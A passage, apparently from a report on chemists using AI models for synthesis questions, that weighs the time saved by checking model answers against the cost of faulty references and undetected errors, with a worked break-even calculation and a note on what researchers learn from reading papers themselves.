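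A trial synthesis of a gram or less usually makes enough material for diffraction and limits the harm if something goes wrong. It tests all five choices at once, including those nobody thought to question, so a failure does not show which choice was wrong. One success is only modest evidence, since a recipe that works half of the time will pass even two trials in a row a quarter of the time.

### Whether checking is worth the time

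Checking an answer is often much quicker than finding one. A chemist searching for a precursor may have to read dozens of papers to find the one that matters, but can start checking a specific suggestion with a single paper and a balanced equation. Specialists who graded complete recipes for AlchemyBench needed 23 minutes per answer, much less than an afternoon of library research or a two-day furnace run.

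This argument holds only for claims that the answer contains. Reading Codex's 42 articles carefully would not have revealed the other 60. A chemist who needs to know that nobody has made a compound, or that no safer precursor exists, has to search again by other means, so the model adds a step instead of replacing one. Similarly, checking each item on a hazard list does not reveal hazards that the list omits.

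Fixing references can also use up the time a model saves. The models in Hell and colleagues' study suggested about 80 references per project that the expert had not chosen. At two minutes each, checking them would take more than two and a half hours, and about two-thirds would need correction or removal. If the references had as few errors as those from ChatGPT Pro 5.5, most of that work would disappear, but the expert would still have to judge whether the papers are the right ones.

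A rough calculation shows how much the stakes matter. Suppose an ordinary search takes eight hours, asking and checking takes two, and an error that slips through costs 40 hours of failed experiments. The model is worth using as long as it adds fewer than 15 undetected errors per 100 questions compared with the ordinary search:

(8 − 2) ÷ 40 = 0.15

If an undetected error leads to 400 lost hours, as it might by ruining an instrument, the allowance falls to 1.5 per 100. No study has measured these quantities for chemists, so a laboratory would have to estimate them from its own records. Injuries do not belong in this calculation, so the hazard review should not depend on it.

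The calculation also leaves out what a researcher learns from reading the papers. Al Kalbani and colleagues argue that handing over parts of a literature review does a disservice to doctoral students, who need to know the context of their own work. A chemist who reads 30 papers on bismuth ferrite to settle on one temperature also learns that bismuth evaporates, and can better judge the next answer. An experienced chemist who needs a routine value for a side project, however, loses little by skipping that reading.
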